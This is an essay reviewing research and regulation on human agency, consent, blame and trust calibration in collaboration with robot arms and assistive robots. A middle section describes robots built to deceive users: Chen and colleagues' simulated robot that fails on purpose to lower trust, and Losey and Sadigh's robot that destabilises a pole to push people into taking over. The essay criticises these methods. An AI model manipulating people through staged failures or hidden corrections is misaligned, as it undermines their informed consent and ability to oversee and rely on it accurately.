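People can object to being moved even when the movement is safe. For example, a stranger might take a blind pedestrian by the arm and steer them across a road. Even if the pedestrian wanted to cross and arrives unharmed, the stranger should have asked first. The argument from self-direction is that the same objection applies to robots.

1. People have a right to direct their own bodies.
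2. Moving someone's body, or altering a movement they are making, violates this right unless they have effectively consented.
3. A good result does not cancel the violation.
4. Someone who designs or sets up a robot to do this without effective consent therefore wrongs the person, even if the result is good.

A person's consent is effective only if they know roughly what the robot will do, can refuse without a serious penalty, and can change their mind during the movement. A fitter who signed a consent form on their first day may not meet the last condition if they now can't hold back an arm with a very stiff virtual spring. Consent also fails if the person gave it because the robot seemed more capable than it is.

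The argument seems to rule out too much. Power steering alters a driver's movements, and anyone carrying one end of a panel feels pulls from the other end. If every pull needed permission, people couldn't carry things together. Hardly anyone would object to being pulled out of the path of a lorry without being asked first.

But a person can consent to a kind of help in advance. Someone who switches on a drilling guide set to 15 degrees has agreed to small corrections that keep the drill at that angle, but not to drilling a different hole. They don't need to approve each correction. Whether the robot's force serves a goal the person has chosen, and whether the person can escape that force, matter more than the arbitration weight α. A robot with an α of 0.9 may wrong nobody if it is taking the arm to the cup the user wants, while one with an α of 0.6 is working against the user if it keeps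 pulling towards the bottle. A robot can be excused for acting without consent in an emergency, because there is no time to ask and almost everyone would agree to the rescue afterwards, but only until the emergency ends.

It is harder to know how serious the wrong is. A 2-newton nudge to a drill is a trivial wrong, if it is a wrong at all. A feeding robot that brings the fork before the person is ready may use no more force, but eating is intimate, and someone who can't move their arms has few ways to stop it.

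### Blame without control

A third argument concerns what happens after an accident.

1. It is fair to blame someone for an outcome only if they could have foreseen it and had enough control to prevent it.
2. A person who works with a robot may lack both, especially when the robot does most of the movement.
3. Other people are likely to blame them anyway when something goes wrong.
4. To treat them fairly, an employer must therefore give them real control or make sure that responsibility lies with someone else.

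Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, worried that sometimes nobody could fairly be blamed. If a machine learns from experience, its makers can't fully predict what it will do, and its operator can't control it closely enough. Suppose a robot arm and a fitter carry panels together. Over thousands of carries the arm has learned to take shortcuts, and one day it swings a panel into a colleague. No programmer wrote that movement, and the fitter couldn't have prevented it.

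In practice, people often find someone to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines well-known accidents involving automated systems, including the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447, and the media coverage of them. It describes how responsibility can fall on a person who had only limited control over what the system did. The term comes from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technological system. This can happen by accident or on purpose, according to a summary of Elish's work by EPIC, a network of ethnographers who work in industry.

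A fitter can end up in this position without anyone intending it. If an arm moves a panel at half a metre per second and turns towards a pillar only in the last 20 cm, the fitter has 0.4 seconds to recognise the problem and overpower the arm. An accident investigator could truthfully write that the fitter was holding the panel, had a stop button and did not press it.

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets out two conditions for the control that responsibility requires. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. Under the tracing condition, its actions must be traceable to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what it can do and recognises their responsibility for it.

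Having a hand on the controls is neither necessary nor sufficient for tracking or tracing. Tracking fails if the arm ignores the fitter's gentle pushes, because the fitter's reason for pushing then doesn't affect where the arm goes. Tracing fails if nobody at the workshop or the manufacturer understands the conditions in which the arm's camera fails to detect pillars.

Nyholm (2018), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, argues that there is much less room for responsibility gaps than many ethicists think, because robots seldom act on their own. He writes mainly about automated cars and military robots, and describes them as collaborators whose actions humans initiate, supervise and manage. On this view, responsibility lies with the people who run the collaboration. In a workshop, those people may be the engineer who set the robot arm's stiffness and the manager who set its speed.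 An investigator who assumes the fitter was in charge, because the fitter was closest, would close the responsibility gap by making the fitter a moral crumple zone, someone blamed for a failure they had little control over.

An employer could accept this argument about unfair blame and still leave the fitter with no control. If the manufacturer pays for every accident and fitters are never at fault under company rules, nobody is unfairly blamed, so the argument seems to give no further reason to preserve the fitter's agency. One reply is that people care about more than compensation. A fitter who was holding a panel when it hit a colleague will probably wonder what they could have done, even if the rules clear them of fault, and real control might have let them prevent the accident.

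Still, the objection is largely right. Fairness requires responsibility to match control, and an employer can achieve this by giving the fitter less responsibility or more control. The worst option is to add a token control, such as a stop button that nobody could reach in time, because the fitter can then be blamed for accidents they still can't prevent.

### Skill and meaningful work

*Robots in the Workplace* (Smids, Nyholm and Berkers, 2020) argues that robots can threaten or support each of five aspects of meaningful work: pursuing a purpose, social relationships, exercising skills and developing oneself, self-esteem and recognition, and autonomy. The case for keeping agency depends mainly on skill and autonomy.

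1. Exercising skill and making decisions are part of what makes work worthwhile.
2. Many people have no equally good opportunity to do these things outside their jobs.
3. A robot that takes over the skilled decisions leaves its human partner with fewer such opportunities.
4. Employers therefore have a reason to leave some of those decisions to people, even if the robot would make them slightly better.

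Losing a skill could plausibly also make work less safe, because a fitter who never steers a panel may steer badly when the arm fails. But the experiments described so far lasted from a few minutes to a few weeks, so they don't show how quickly someone who works beside a cobot loses a skill over months or years.

Critics can fairly call the argument nostalgic. Few carpenters want to saw every plank by hand, and a 55-year-old fitter with a damaged shoulder may gladly give up some craftsmanship for a job that doesn't hurt. Some people find all the meaning they need outside work. Robots also create skilled jobs, such as teaching a robot arm a new movement.

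These points count against preserving every old skill, which the argument for agency doesn't require. A robot can bear the weight while the fitter steers, which protects the fitter's shoulder and leaves them the work that takes judgement. New skilled jobs help only if existing workers get them, and a company may hire one robot programmer and leave ten fitters loading panels.

The gains and losses may also fall on different people. If a robot makes fitters' experience unnecessary, the company saves time, while the fitters lose an advantage in negotiating their pay or finding another job. But people differ in how much they value skilled work, so this argument best supports asking workers which parts of the job they want to keep.

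### Delegating as a use of agency

Choosing to hand a task to a robot is itself a way of setting a goal and acting on it, so people don't always lose agency when they do this. Someone who takes a taxi to the station still decides where to go and when, and can read on the way. Suppose a disabled person has the energy for four hours of activity a day, and dressing and eating take up two of them. A robot that did both could nearly double the time they have for everything else, which might give them more control over their life even though they would do less of the physical work themselves.

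This is a good reason not to equate agency with effort or with a low α. But it applies only to what a person has decided to hand over. Motor slacking and lapses of attention involve no decision, and the fitter may not know they have happened. Someone can choose to let the arm lead and then drift into a dependence they would have refused if asked. They might also approve of the dependence once they knew about it, but someone would have to tell them.

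Delegating a task is a free choice when the person could do it themselves instead, but delegating can also remove that alternative over time. The taxi passenger can still drive tomorrow, but a fitter who has let a robot arm do the steering for five years may no longer be able to hang a panel well without it, even if they are allowed to switch it off. Each day's decision to use the arm may have been reasonable, yet together those decisions left the fitter with no real choice. Training AI agents to keep a person's options open could help, if researchers can do it.

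What someone delegates also matters. A person who tells a feeding robot to bring the soup delegates the movement, but letting it choose every meal delegates the goal too. People sometimes enjoy letting someone else choose, as when they ask a cook to surprise them, but doing so permanently gives up much more control.

### Three hard cases

A woman who can't move her arms may want her feeding robot to run fully automatically. The argument from self-direction supports her, because making her approve every bite for the sake of her agency would override a decision she has made about her own body. For safety, she needs a stop she can operate herself, perhaps by voice or by turning her head, but she doesn't need to steer the fork. If the fork injures her, her choice of full automation doesn't make the injury her fault.

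Keeping up her skill is a reason for her to do more herself only if she enjoys the practice or could lose movement she wants to keep. Other users' lower satisfaction with the autonomous wheelchair-mounted arm is no reason to refuse it to someone who knows what she wants. It matters more that she can choose differently at the next meal.

A factory manager might set cobots to carry only four fifths of each panel's weight, even though they could carry all of it, believing that lifting keeps the fitters fit and alert. Assist-as-needed robots similarly limit the help they give stroke patients, but the patients' extra effort serves their own goal, which is to recover. The fitters are there to hang panels. If nobody asked them, the manager is using their bodies for a purpose they didn't choose.

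The manager could answer that nobody is moving the fitters' arms, and that an employer doesn't owe its workers the best possible machine. This makes the policy less objectionable than physically moving people. But fitters who have to lift to keep their jobs can't easily refuse, and they are capable of judging what is good for them. A better justification would be that a colleague could get hurt if the fitters were too out of practice to take over. The manager could then require some unaided carries, as airlines require pilots to practise, but would need evidence that these carries reduce the danger.

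The final case is a fitter who feels in control but isn't. The cobot silently removes 90% of every positioning error, like the computer in Ueda and colleagues' tracking task, and the fitter believes the straight panels are all their own work. All four arguments still apply, even though the fitter is happy and the panels are straight. The fitter has no reason to check the cobot's steering. They can't have consented to corrections they don't know about, even though these serve their goal. If the cobot misplaces a panel, they will sincerely accept the blame, because they think they placed it. They will find out how much skill they lack when they next have to work without the cobot.

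Even when the cobot works, a pleasant illusion can harm a fitter in a workshop by hiding what they need to know to decide how far to rely on the cobot and whether to practise. The same illusion may be harmless in a computer game. The employer could solve this problem by telling the fitter about the correction and switching it off now and then. That might lower the fitter's ratings of their sense of agency, so a company that tried to maximise those ratings would have a motive not to tell them.

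### What European law and international standards require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689; current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page) requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article defines as the possible tendency to automatically rely or over-rely on the system's output.

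The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the AI Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products that certain other EU laws regulate. The Omnibus also removed machinery from the group of products to which Article 14 applies directly. The Commission must instead add the relevant requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts (detailed rules it adopts under powers in an existing law), which must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP (2026), a French occupational-safety organisation, notes that the effect will depend on what the acts contain. Medical devices remain in the group to which the AI Act applies directly, so Article 14 may still cover a rehabilitation robot.

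The European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) sets safety requirements for the design of machines, including cobots. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to the consultancy IBF Solutions. Manufacturers can also follow ISO 10218, a voluntary international standard for industrial robots. ISO (2025) revised both parts of the standard, and Part 2 covers robots installed for a particular job.

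| | Protection of the body | Provisions that affect reliance | Provisions that affect agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-2:2025 | Stops, guards, safe distances and limits on contact | Status signals and instructions, as safety measures | Hand guiding, as a safety measure |
| Machinery Regulation | Emergency stops, protection from moving parts, a defined task and movement space | Avoiding monitoring that requires lengthy concentration; explaining planned actions to operators | Avoiding a work rate set by the machine; keeping the machine correctable so that it stays safe |
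| AI Act, Article 14 | Reducing risks to health and safety | Understanding the system's limits; awareness of automation bias | Power to refuse, override, reverse or stop |

ISO 10218 essentially protects only the body. A robot arm could stay within every contact limit and still steer a fitter along a path they didn't choose. Part 2 doesn't use the term "collaborative robot", because only a whole application, including the tool and the workpiece, can count as collaborative. This makes sense for injuries, since a gentle arm holding a knife is still dangerous. Part 2 also excludes healthcare and aids for physically impaired people, and ISO lists similar exclusions for Part 1, so the standard doesn't cover the feeding robot or the stroke patient's exercise robot.

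The Machinery Regulation goes further. Its provision on monitoring is directly relevant to complacency, and its provision on cobots explaining what they will do and why gives people a better basis for relying on them. But the regulation lists both provisions among ergonomic principles for reducing discomfort, fatigue and stress, so they don't clearly protect a fitter who is comfortable but has no control. Manufacturers must also limit the need for operators to intervene, which they could do by leaving operators nothing to decide. They must also reduce fatigue to the minimum possible, so they would struggle to justify a cobot designed to make healthy workers lift more than necessary.

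Article 14 comes closest to protecting agency, but it gives powers to whoever is assigned to oversee the system, who could be a supervisor at a screen rather than the fitter holding the panel. An overseer who is able to remain aware of automation bias may still not resist it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for reducing this bias between providers and deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Under Article 26, deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Omnibus does not require the Commission to carry Article 26 over into the Machinery Regulation, so employers who use cobots may never have that duty.

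Regulators also have to decide what counts as effective oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) covers tests ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments. An experiment is needed to find out whether people press a robot arm's stop button in time, because a checklist can only confirm that the arm has one.

Some AI systems that guide physical work will probably fall outside these rules. Under the European Union's new definition, an AI system has no safety function if its only purpose is to assist the user, improve performance or add convenience. Smart glasses that show an assembler which part to fit next may not count as high-risk. Software that steers a heavy robot arm still might, because the definition of a safety component also includes parts whose failure endangers people. Employers who provide the glasses must still help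 their staff understand AI, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level of understanding.

None of these provisions gives a fitter the right to choose how much a cobot helps, or requires anyone to ask before the cobot alters the fitter's movements. They also do little for a fitter who is unfairly blamed. The Machinery Regulation requires machines with self-evolving behaviour to be able to record how their safety software makes decisions, and the records must be kept for a year. These records could show that the fitter never had time to react. But under the regulation they serve only to show a national authority, on request, that the machine meets the requirements, so this provision gives the fitter no right to see them.

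## How can a robot bring a person's reliance into line with its ability?

A robot can influence how much people rely on it by choosing the order of its tasks, making mistakes on purpose, or showing what it is about to do and how likely it is to succeed. Experiments have found that several of these methods make people faster, more comfortable or more willing to let the robot work. Very few have tested whether people also rely on the robot less when it is bad at the job, which they must do for their reliance to match its ability.

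### Three bottles, a can and a wine glass

In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) had people clear a table with a robot arm. The table held three sealed water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. The robot reached for one object at a time, and the person could let it continue or move the object themselves. Participants knew in advance how many points each outcome would earn.

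| | Bottle | Can of fish | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Break-even chance of success | 0% | 67% | 75% |

The last row gives the threshold from the rule L / (G + L), which is 9/12, or 75%, for the glass and 4/6, or 67%, for the can. There is no loss if the robot drops a bottle, so a person should let even a very clumsy robot try one.

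People can make the right choice without knowing exactly how able the robot is. Someone who thinks the arm succeeds with wine glasses 95% of the time, when the true figure is 80%, over-trusts it as *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect* (2021) defines the term, but is still right to let it try. Letting the arm try is the right choice when it succeeds more than 75% of the time, so reliance goes wrong only when the person's belief and the true rate fall on opposite sides of that figure.

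### A robot that estimates trust

A robot can't observe trust directly, so Chen and colleagues' software treats it as a number from 1 to 7 and infers it from what the person does. To build the model, they showed videos of the robot online to 222 people, who chose whether to step in and rated their trust after each object. In one round of data collection the robot always succeeded, and in another it often failed.

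The model's rule for how trust changes is

new trust = a × old trust + b + random variation,

where a and b depend on the object and on whether the robot succeeded, the robot failed or the person stepped in. Trust generally rose after a success, fell after a failure, and stayed level or dropped slightly when the person stepped in. People who trusted the robot more also lost more trust when it failed. With invented values of a = 0.6 and b = 0.4 for a broken glass, trust would fall from 6 to 4, but only from 2 to 1.6.

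A second rule links trust to interventions. The software converts trust into the chance of success that the person probably expects for the object, and works out the expected score from letting the robot try. The probability that the person lets it try is then

1 / (1 + e^(−expected score)).

In the model, someone who gives the robot a 50% chance with the glass expects to lose 3 points and lets it try 5% of the time. At 75% they expect zero points and let it try half the time, and at 90% they expect to gain 1.8 points and let it try 86% of the time. The model's predictions are odd for cheap objects, since a person who is certain that the robot can lift a bottle expects to gain one point but still steps in 27% of the time.

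This model fitted people's choices only slightly better than one in which their beliefs about the robot never changed (log-likelihoods of −153.4 and −156.4), even though it had more parameters. The fit is therefore modest evidence that changes in trust drive interventions.

The robot's software can update its estimate of a person's trust after each choice the person makes. In a hypothetical example, the software starts by assigning equal probabilities to low and high trust. People with low trust would protect a glass 80% of the time, and people with high trust 20%. If the person protects the glass, the probability of low trust rises to 80%. Their choice about a bottle would reveal less, because people have little reason to protect a bottle whether or not they trust the robot.

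The software uses these estimates to plan with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard method for choosing actions when some relevant facts are hidden. It compares sequences of actions by their expected total score, which accounts for how each action affects trust and therefore later interventions.

### Why the robot cleared the bottles first

Chen and colleagues tested the planner on 201 people online, who watched videos, and on 20 people who worked with a real arm. They compared two robots, neither of which ever failed. About half of each group had a robot that ignored changes in trust and took the most valuable objects first, starting with the glass. The others had one that took those changes into account. It started with the bottles, which people had little reason to stop it from taking, and left the glass until last, when its successes had raised their trust.

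Teams with the trust-planning robot scored significantly more points, both online (p = .006) and with the real arm (p = .004). Online, people intervened 54% less often on the can and 31% less often on the glass. With the real arm, nobody in the trust-planning group intervened on the can, and two of the ten people intervened on the glass, compared with seven of ten in the other group (71% fewer). Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in 14, so the online result is stronger evidence that the trust-planning robot reduced interventions on the glass.

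Since the robot always succeeded, every intervention lost the team points. Stepping in was often reasonable given what people could know, although Chen and colleagues describe those who protected the glass as having poorly calibrated trust. By Laplace's rule, a person who has never seen the robot work should estimate its chance of success at 1/2, below the 75% needed to justify letting it handle the glass. After three successful bottles, the estimate rises to 4/5. So by the time the trust-planning robot reached for the glass, it had given people enough evidence to rely on it, provided that success with bottles is a fair guide to success with wine glasses.

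Handling the plastic bottles before the glass would mislead people if the robot's success with the bottles isn't a fair guide to how well it handles glass. A robot that grips plastic well but crushes glass would gain their trust with the bottles and then break the glass. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they modelled trust as a single number for the whole system, although people's trust in its separate functions may differ.

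Average trust over the whole task also did not differ significantly between the two robots. Chen and colleagues think this is partly because early successes raise trust more than later ones, so people who let the comparison robot take the glass first gained a lot of trust at once. The trust-planning robot did give people more evidence of its ability before it reached for the glass. A designer could get much of the same benefit from a fixed rule to start with the objects that matter least if dropped. The comparison robot started with the glass, so the experiments don't show that estimating each person's trust adds anything to such a rule.

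### Failing on purpose

Chen and colleagues then simulated a robot that would drop the glass nine times in ten. This robot would lose an average of 7.8 points per attempt (0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9), so the person should step in. When the robot could choose only the order of the objects, it took the glass first, because trust was lowest then and the simulated person was most likely to stop it.

The researchers next allowed the robot to fail on purpose and cut the reward for a bottle from 1 point to 0.3. The robot now reached for the can first, to test the simulated person's trust. If the person let it continue, the software inferred that trust was high, and the robot deliberately failed with the three bottles before reaching for the glass. If the person took over the can, the software inferred that trust was already low, so the robot did not need to fail on purpose.

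The rewards explain this behaviour, which makes sense only when deliberate failures lose few points. Failing with three bottles loses 0.9 points, while a person who leaves the glass to the robot loses 7.8 on average. The failures are therefore worthwhile if they make the person more likely to protect the glass by about 12 percentage points. At the original reward of 1 point per bottle, they would have to raise that likelihood by about 38 percentage points.

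Over 10,000 simulated runs, the robot that could fail deliberately scored an average of −1.36 points, compared with −1.65 for a robot that tried to maximise trust. The difference supports Chen and colleagues' conclusion that more trust is not always better. But they tested deliberate failure only in simulation, so their results don't show how real people would respond to it.

Both robots also did worse than a person clearing the whole table alone, who would score zero. The simulation required the robot to reach for every object that remained. If it had been allowed to clear the can and the bottles and leave the glass to the person, the team could have scored up to 2.9 points without any deception.

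### Is deliberate failure deceptive?

A robot that drops a bottle on purpose gives the person false evidence that it can't hold one, and the person decides what to do next on that basis. Even if things turn out well, the robot's designers have manipulated the person's decision and undermined their consent to working with the robot.

One reply is that the deception serves the person's own goal, since they would rather pick up three sealed bottles than sweep up broken glass. Their decision about the glass is also correct. But they now have a false belief about the bottles and may keep carrying bottles by hand the next day, so the robot has prevented over-reliance with the glass by encouraging under-reliance with the bottles.

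People could also agree to staged mistakes in advance. Staff accept fire drills without knowing when each one will happen, and a workshop could tell its fitters that the robot arm will sometimes make a harmless error to keep them alert. This would remove most of the deception, but also much of the effect that Chen and colleagues' robot depended on. A fitter who knows that some errors are staged learns less from each one about what the arm can do, and may dismiss a real fault as another drill. Staged errors could still give people practice in catching mistakes, but that is a different purpose from lowering their trust.

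Chen and colleagues justify deceiving people by saying that their robot arm couldn't speak. That is a weak reason when people could learn from a warning light, a label or a sentence during training that the arm drops wine glasses. The researchers also assume in their model that people don't expect the robot to deceive them, so the method could stop working once users found out about it.

In *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, Losey and Sadigh (2019) tested a related kind of deception on ten volunteers. Each volunteer used a keyboard to help a virtual robot balance a pole on a simulated cart. In one version the robot always helped, and in the other it pushed the pole off balance at the start so that the person would take over. People did more of the work in the second version, but the pole stayed upright less of the time.

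The volunteers were also mistaken about the robot's goal. Their agreement that it was trying to keep the pole upright fell from 5.60 to 3.45 on a 7-point scale, although this was part of its objective in both versions. Yet they felt they understood the two versions about equally well (5.45 and 5.05), so they would have had no reason to ask questions.

Losey and Sadigh suggest that such robots could be useful in rehabilitation, where too much assistance is a common problem. Assist-as-needed control already limits assistance there without misleading patients about what the robot is trying to do.

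### Showing a limit honestly

A robot can show what it can't do without pretending to fail. *Getting to Know One Another* (Lee, Fong and colleagues, 2020) had 28 people fill shopping lists with a real robot called Fetch. The robot couldn't see the list or pick up small sweets, and the person couldn't take the corrosive cleaner. The robot succeeded in choosing undamaged yellow cups 80% of the time, compared with 50% for the person. The robot could hover its hand above the sweets to show that it couldn't pick them up.

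The robot's software received a bonus when the person's estimated belief about the robot's ability matched the truth. The bonus depended on how far the believed and real chances of success and failure overlapped. If the robot chooses a good cup 80% of the time and the person believes it does so 50% of the time, the overlap is 0.5 for success plus 0.2 for failure, or 0.7. If the person believes the robot never fails, the overlap is 0.8. The overlap reaches 1 only when the belief is accurate, so the bonus rewards correcting overestimates as well as underestimates.

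By contrast, *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (Yu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) presents a planner that lets designers set explicit requirements for trust, and tests it on 21 people in a driving simulator. In one example, the driver's trust must never fall to the lowest of seven levels, and must have at least an even chance of being at one of the top two when the car reaches its destination. Neither requirement depends on how well the car drives, so a car could meet both and still leave its driver trusting it too much.

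In Lee and colleagues' experiment, teams whose robot modelled both partners' abilities scored more points over the last three of five rounds than teams whose robot modelled neither (p = .002). They also reported more trust in the robot at the end (p = .037). People's judgements of which partner was better at each item gradually became more accurate. This improvement is more direct evidence of calibration than a trust rating, but people may learn something from five rounds with any robot, and the reported tests compare the two robots only on scores and ratings, not on the accuracy of people's beliefs. Some of the extra points may also have come from the software learning what the person could do.

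Another problem is that Lee and colleagues excluded four participants who said the robot was worse than they were at picking up the cleaner, even though the participants couldn't pick it up at all. These participants may not have been paying attention, but they held the kind of false belief about the robot's ability that the experiment was meant to correct.

*Show Me What You Can Do* describes a 2021 online experiment with a clearer measure of calibration. People watched three simulated robots move before clearing a table with them. The researchers measured the overlap between where people thought each robot's hand could reach and where it actually could.

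### Motion that reveals the robot's guess

In shared control, people also need to know which goal the software has inferred. When two objects lie in nearly the same direction, a straight path towards one looks like a path towards the other. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, programmed a robot to choose legible motion, which makes its goal obvious early. For each possible movement, their software calculates

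legibility = log(probability if the person wanted the inferred goal / probability if they wanted the most similar alternative).

A movement scores 0 if it fits a tissue and a cup equally well, and about 1.1 if it is three times as likely for the tissue as for the cup. The software multiplies this score by a chosen weight and adds the result to a measure of progress towards the goal. If the weight is high enough, the robot swings out to one side before it turns towards the tissue.

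Twenty people tried this in a two-dimensional simulation. The researchers paused each trial halfway and asked whether the robot had understood the person's intention and which goal it had inferred.

| | Ordinary assistance | Medium legibility | High legibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person thought the robot had understood | 38% | 96% | 99% |
| Person identified the inferred goal | 54% | 96% | 99% |
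| Intuitiveness (1 to 10) | 3.90 | 6.70 | 8.35 |
| Quality of collaboration (1 to 10) | 4.25 | 7.00 | 6.95 |

With ordinary assistance, people identified the goal barely more often than they would have by guessing. The layout made this likely, since the two objects were 36 pixels apart and about 550 pixels from the start. Some participants found the most legible motion too assertive, which may be why it didn't improve ratings of the collaboration any further.

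Fifteen people then used a game controller to steer a real arm towards one of two boxes 8 cm apart. The arm continued by itself when they let go of the stick, so they could stop steering once they saw it was heading for the right box. With legible motion, they used the controller 27% less and found the robot more intuitive, but took 11.1 seconds instead of 9.9. The drop in controller use is evidence that legible motion reduces under-reliance, because people duplicated less of the robot's work.

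Calibration would also require people to steer more when the robot is heading for the wrong box. Liu and colleagues did not test confident wrong guesses, and they warn that legible motion could make such a guess more noticeable but also harder to ignore. In their system, the robot's share of the command can reach 80% when the software is confident and the arm is near the goal. A person who notices the error at that point may be unable to stop the arm by pushing the stick the other way, so legible motion is more useful if the person keeps enough control to correct the error.

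### Cues in how readily the arm moves

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field*, made a robot arm reveal the goal its software had inferred by responding differently in each direction. When the software has low confidence in the goal, the arm moves easily in the favoured direction and sluggishly in the opposite one. With the paper's settings, and with confidence at half the threshold for leaving this mode, an arm moving at 10 cm per second meets 1 newton of resistance in the favoured direction, 2 at right angles to it and 3 in the opposite direction. When confidence is high, a virtual spring guides the arm instead, and the spring is stiffer when the person's command agrees with the software's.

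Twelve people used a game controller or a force-feedback device to grasp stationery with a robot arm. Those using the game controller could notice the resistance only by watching how the arm moved. Participants finished faster with the resistance cues than with ordinary shared control or no shared control, and their commands agreed more closely with the robot's. They also gave higher trust ratings, and ten preferred the system with the cues. Nine had a background in robotics, so newcomers may find the cues harder to interpret.

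In some trials, a sound signaled people to switch to a different object partway through, which left the software with an outdated guess. When people switched back and forth, ordinary shared control produced more disagreement than direct control, while the new cues reduced that disagreement.

But disagreement can fall because the software adjusts to the person's goal or because the person gives in to the robot. The cues make giving in more likely because the resistance and the spring affect the movement as well as conveying information. These participants had instructions about which object to grasp, so they had a reason not to give in. An undecided person might take whichever object the arm made easier to reach. The researchers did not vary how reliable the robot was, so the experiment shows gains in speed, agreement and trust but not in calibration.

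### Projected plans and stated confidence

A robot can also display its plan before it moves. Chen, Xu and colleagues point out that a separate screen divides the operator's attention, augmented reality often needs extra hardware, and coloured lights and sounds can convey only simple messages. Projecting the plan onto the workspace avoids some of these problems. If a robot arm carries a panel at half a metre per second and projects its route two metres ahead, a fitter has four seconds to notice that the route runs into a pillar.

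There is less evidence that people use such displays to decide when to rely on a robot. In Biton and colleagues' experiment, students worked faster with projected instructions, but the researchers didn't test whether they relied on the cobot more when it was right than when it was wrong. A projected plan also shows what the robot will try to do, but not whether it will succeed. For example, people who see a line leading to a wine glass can't tell from it whether the gripper can hold the glass.

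A robot can indicate its ability by stating how confident it is. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022), people guided a simulated robot across a grid online and could switch at any time between steering it and letting it navigate by itself. When the robot gave them an assessment of its own proficiency beforehand, they divided control in a way that better matched its actual proficiency, and they performed better. Their self-reported trust rose only slightly.

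Conlon and colleagues provide the most direct evidence among these studies that a method can calibrate reliance, because they compared what people left to the robot with how good the robot was. A questionnaire alone could have missed most of the effect. *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* similarly cautions that the trust questionnaires used in that 2026 study may not pick up changes from moment to moment. But steering a robot across a grid on a screen is very different from carrying a panel with one. An assessment given before the task also can't warn people about a problem that arises during it.

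The robot's confidence also has to be accurate. If an arm reports a 90% chance of lifting the wine glass but succeeds only 70% of the time, a person who trusts the report will let the arm try, and will lose an average of 0.6 points per glass. Chen and colleagues' simulated robot dropped bottles to get the person to protect the glass. A robot that reports its confidence accurately for each object can get the same result openly. If it reported 99% for the bottles and 10% for the glass, the person would know to protect the glass without doubting the robot's grip on the bottles.

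People may find it harder to judge a robot from its performance when they are busy. In the pyramid-building experiment by Guo and colleagues, people's trust fell more when the finished pyramid had a higher risk of collapse, but only at low and medium mental load. At high load, trust was not significantly related to this risk. A spoken warning might therefore help a fitter who is too busy to watch how well the arm is performing, unless a difficult lift takes so much attention that they miss the warning too.

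## Can an AI agent be trained to help without taking over?

A robot's software can also learn by trial and error when to help. In this method, called reinforcement learning, the software tries actions, receives a reward when they turn out well, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. If the reward depends only on finishing the task, an assistant that is better at the task than its user will tend to learn to take over. That can be a loss for the user even when the task goes well, because people have reasons to keep control besides the result. Researchers have therefore tried limiting how far an assistant may depart from the user's command, rewarding it for keeping the user's options open, and making it treat the user's goal as unknown.

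### Correcting as little as possible

*Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) describes an assistant, called a copilot, trained to stay close to the user's commands. The copilot estimates the total reward it can expect after taking each available action. It discards actions whose expected reward is too far below the best one's, then takes the remaining action most like the user's command.

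A setting called the tolerance determines how far is too far. The copilot measures each action's value from that of the worst action, and keeps an action only if

value above the worst ≥ (1 − tolerance) × best action's value above the worst.

Reddy and colleagues write the tolerance as α, but unlike the arbitration weight, a higher value gives the person more control.

Suppose a user steers a robot arm carrying a load with a joystick and pushes left. The software has detected a pillar on the left, so it estimates the value of going left at 2, straight on at 8 and right at 10. Subtracting the worst action's value from each gives 0, 6 and 8.

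| Tolerance | Value an action needs | Actions that remain | What the arm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | Right | Goes right |
| 0.2 | 6.4 | Right | Goes right |
| 0.6 | 3.2 | Straight on, right | Goes straight on |
| 1 | 0 | All three | Goes left |

At any tolerance below 1, the arm never takes the action with the lowest estimated value, which protects a user who hasn't seen the pillar. But if the camera mistakes a shadow on the left for the pillar, and the real pillar is straight ahead, the user is right to push left. At a tolerance of 0.6, the arm overrides the user and drives into the pillar.

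The rule can also overrule people when little is at stake. If the three values were 9.8, 9.9 and 10, the arm would still go straight on at a tolerance of 0.6, although going left would be almost as good. This happens because the rule judges each action relative to the gap between the best and the worst, however small. A fixed margin, for example 3 points, would let the user go left in this case and still keep the arm away from a pillar that would lose it 8 points. But the designer would then have to know what a point is worth in each task.

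In one test, 12 people played *Lunar Lander*, a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. The copilot couldn't detect the flags, so it could infer the landing site only from the player's actions. With the tolerance at 0.6, every player had significantly more successful landings and significantly fewer crashes than when playing alone. The pairs also landed successfully more often than the copilot alone, but they crashed more often too. Reddy and colleagues asked players about their experience only informally. Players found the copilot helpful in avoiding crashes, but somewhat inconsistent and too aggressive in steadying the craft.

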